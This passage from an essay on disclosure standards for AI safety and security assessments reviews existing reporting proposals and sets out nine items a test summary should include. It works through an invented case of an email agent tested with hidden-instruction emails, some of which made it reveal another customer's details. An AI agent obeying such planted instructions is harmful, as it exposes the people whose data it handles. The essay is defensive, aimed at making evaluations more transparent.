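Later evidence suggests that incomplete reporting is still normal. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. These figures cover tests of all kinds, so they may not hold for safety tests alone, but they are a reason to be cautious about a score that nobody else has reproduced.

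Existing standards also don't cover the bank's main worry well. STREAM leaves out red-teaming, in which people actively try to break a model's safeguards. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives useful advice, for example that testers should acknowledge what they excluded and record each change to their method, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But it also leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. So neither document covers a test of whether a stranger's hidden instruction can hijack an agent.

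Two other proposals come closer. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for reporting the context and practical constraints of any kind of AI audit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers outside tests of abilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, testers following the playbook should disclose the system tested, its tools, their methods and resources, and how they checked the results. That list doesn't include who could block publication, although OpenAI's contracts let the company block it.

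### Sorting information by who may see it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information about biological tests into three tiers. The public would get the research question, the general method, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also get detailed threat scenarios, methods and analysis. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets would go only to those who need them to make a decision. A developer could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

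For eight of the 18 kinds of information, the tier may depend on the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test had revealed an exploitable weakness that greatly increased the danger. Withholding the name is sensible for a single dangerous finding, but as a general rule, this practice gives readers who know about it a reason to suspect bad news whenever something is missing, and it may falsely reassure readers who don't. A fixed timetable would avoid the problem. If a company published every result 90 days after the test, readers could infer nothing from the delay.

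The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because such a claim asks for the most trust and its supporting evidence is usually the least useful to an attacker. UK AISI, the British institute that built Zero Energy, describes a similar case by its Canadian counterpart for maximum transparency, with exceptions for hazardous data and jailbreak methods. METR set out its own views in June 2025 in a note called *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*

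### Nine things every summary should include

The list below combines parts of these proposals with facts missing from real summaries. No standards body has adopted it.

1. The exact version and configuration tested, and whether customers use the same one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. A result from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model. The summary should also list the model's tools and the safeguards in force, which OpenAI left unclear when it reported 0% violations for GPT-6 Astra.

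2. What the assessor excluded, and why. METR's exclusion of developer sandboxes was the only hint that researchers' own servers might be a weak point. Brundage and colleagues would require a reason for each exclusion, such as limited resources, irrelevance or denial of access. The last should worry a reader most.

3. The dates of the assessment and the events that would void it. METR replaced its main testing software after the date its auditor had assessed. It disclosed the change, but readers could not tell how much of the auditor's opinion still applied.

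4. Who chose and paid the assessor, and who could block publication. People who relied on Delve's customers would have wanted to know that Delve had introduced the auditor. Readers of two of METR's reviews needed to know that Anthropic could have vetoed them.

5. The assessor's access and effort, in working hours. Judging by the dates alone, the test in Intigriti's sample letter looks comparable to Trail of Bits' test of WhatsApp, which took about 12 times as many hours.

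6. Results with the number of attempts, and the scale used for severity. Without the number of attempts, OpenAI's 0% could have come from 20 trials or 20,000. The scale matters because two firms rated the same WhatsApp flaw high and low.

7. What the company fixed, who retested it and what remains open. The opening of Trail of Bits' later blog post could leave readers unaware of the eight unresolved WhatsApp findings.

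8. A register of omissions, with a statement on whether they matter from someone who has read the full report. It should cover facts the company never wrote into the summary as well as text it removed, since METR learned of the failed scans of Anthropic's training tasks only by asking. The statement should also come out with the summary. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, more than two months after the report.

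9. Every other assessment of the system in the same period, including unpublished and abandoned ones. A company that quietly tries three testers can otherwise publish the best result, and any of the four companies in METR's 2026 project could have left without the public knowing.

Much of this takes little work to report, because the company or its assessor already knows it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own, longer checklist and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

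### Two summaries of the same test

Suppose an online furniture shop deploys an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and replies. A typical summary, invented here, might read:

> An independent security firm tested our AI email agent in September 2026 using industry-standard methods. It found no critical vulnerabilities, and we have addressed all high-risk findings. Our platform is SOC 2 compliant.

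With the nine items, also invented, it might read:

> The firm tested version 4.1 of the agent and then version 4.2, which now answers our customers. The agent can read email, look up orders and send replies, but it cannot issue refunds. Its usual filters were on. The test did not cover attachments, for lack of time, or our model supplier's systems, because we have no access to them. Testing ran from 7 to 25 September 2026. These results lapse on 31 March 2027, or sooner if we change the model, loosen the filters or give the agent a new tool. We chose and paid the firm. We could correct factual errors but could not block publication. Two testers worked 160 hours in total. They had the agent's instructions but not its source code. On version 4.1, 12 of 600 emails with hidden instructions made the agent reveal another customer's details. We rate this "high", the second of five levels, because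 it exposes one customer at a time. We then tightened the filters. On version 4.2, the same firm sent 600 new emails of the same kinds, and none worked. The testers then spent a further 40 hours adapting their attacks and found one method that worked. We have blocked it, but nobody has retested that fix. The firm also sent 5,000 ordinary emails, and the agent sent two replies to the wrong customer. We have not fixed this. We left out the wording of the attacks and the names of two internal systems. The firm has read this summary and confirms that we omitted nothing that would change a reader's conclusions. One other firm tested the agent in the past year. In March, 9 of its 300 attacks on version 3.9 succeeded. We did not publish that result. Our SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the agent's servers but not the model's behaviour.

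Both summaries are accurate. Now suppose the shop expects 2,000 emails with hidden instructions and 200,000 ordinary ones in a year.

| Question | Typical summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a hidden instruction work? | No estimate possible | Below 0.5% with 95% confidence, down from about 2% |
| How many such leaks should the shop expect in a year? | No estimate possible | At most about 10; best guess 3 |
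| How many replies will go to the wrong customer? | The reader has no reason to ask | About 80, with a plausible range of 10 to 290 |
| How long would a skilled attacker need to find a new method? | No estimate possible | About 40 hours, with a plausible range of 7 to 1,600 |
| How risky are attachments? | The reader has no reason to ask | Unknown, so any earlier estimate stands |
| Did the shop pick the best of several results? | Unknown | No, if the list of assessments is complete |

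The agent's ordinary mistakes are a bigger source of leaks than attacks. The typical summary doesn't mention them because they involve no attacker, and a security firm might not normally count them.

The estimate of 40 hours has a very wide range because it rests on a single success, but it is still useful to an insurer. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, a working method costs around $4,000. That may be more than a thief could make from a few furniture orders, but it is much less than the contents of a bank's inbox might be worth. The testers had the agent's instructions, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

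All these figures depend on real emails resembling those in the test. If a fraudster found one reliable method and repeated it, the estimate of leaks would be too low. The best guess of three leaks also depends on the reader treating every failure rate as equally likely at the start. The statement about omissions comes from a firm the shop pays, so a reader might reasonably give it less weight than a statement from an independent reviewer.

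Even the fuller summary doesn't show how often this firm would miss a serious weakness. The shop could estimate this rate by planting ten known flaws in copies of the agent. If the testers missed three, the estimate would be 30%, though with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

### Objections to publishing this much

Most of the nine items have a part that is safe to publish and a part that should go only to a regulator or trusted reviewer.

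| Item | Public | Regulator or trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version, tools, which safeguards were on | Full instructions and filter settings |
| Exclusions | Kinds of system and attack left out, with reasons | Names of the untested systems |
| Dates and voiding events | Everything | Records of changes since the test |
| Choice, payment and publication | Everything except the fee | The contract |
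| Access and effort | Hours, number of testers, type of access | Detailed methods |
| Results | Attempts, successes and severity | Working attacks |
| Fixes | Numbers fixed and open, who retested | Details of open flaws |
| Omissions | Kind, number and reason; the reviewer's statement | The missing material |
| Other assessments | Number, dates, assessors and main results | The full reports |

The most serious objection to such disclosure is that it could help attackers, most clearly when a summary lists what wasn't tested. Anyone who reads that the shop didn't test attachments has an idea for an attack. But an attacker can try an attachment without reading the summary, while customers have no other way to learn that attachments weren't tested. If a gap is unusually dangerous, the shop could tell a trusted reviewer at once and the public after closing it. The delay should have a time limit,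 such as the 12 months in the Forum's example, because otherwise the shop could keep the gap secret by never closing it.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since few of the public items reveal how anything works. The hardest case is testers' methods for drawing out a model's abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to publish these methods but there was no consensus, so it suggested publishing a measure of effort instead, such as the hours spent. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made. The companies may withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, but should still share them with trusted actors, including their home governments. Brundage and colleagues would send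 disputes about redactions to arbitration, so the company wouldn't make the final decision on what counts as a secret.

A company could also game the list. If the shop sent its agent 10,000 clumsy attacks that any filter would stop, it could report an upper bound of 0.03%, which looks better than 0.5%. An example attack, with the dangerous parts removed, would help readers notice this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose their own measures and record them, along with the standard for success, before seeing any results. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make box-ticking harder by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. A company determined to cheat could still do so, but a false number is easier to challenge than a phrase like "industry-standard methods".

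The last objection is that companies will stop looking for flaws if they have to publish what they find. Reporting how much testing was done partly answers this. Suppose a rival shop sends its own agent 50 hidden instructions and none works. It can claim a clean record, but the upper bound on its attack success rate is 6%, 12 times the bound for the shop that found 12 successful attacks and fixed the problem. Customers who understand these figures will prefer the shop that tested more, but those who only count flaws will choose the rival, so insurers and large buyers would have to be the first to reward thorough testing.

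The requirement to list other assessments is the most likely to discourage testing, since a company might avoid hiring a second firm if it would have to disclose the result. It might also call an unwelcome assessment an informal review to avoid listing it. A workable rule could cover every outside assessment and every internal one that informs a decision to release a product, but exempt everyday debugging. Early findings could go to a government in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that developers may already brief agencies voluntarily on preliminary results from their own red-teaming. If developers also had to send the regulator a list of all the assessments they had started, the regulator could check the number in the public summary without publishing anything about the unfinished ones.
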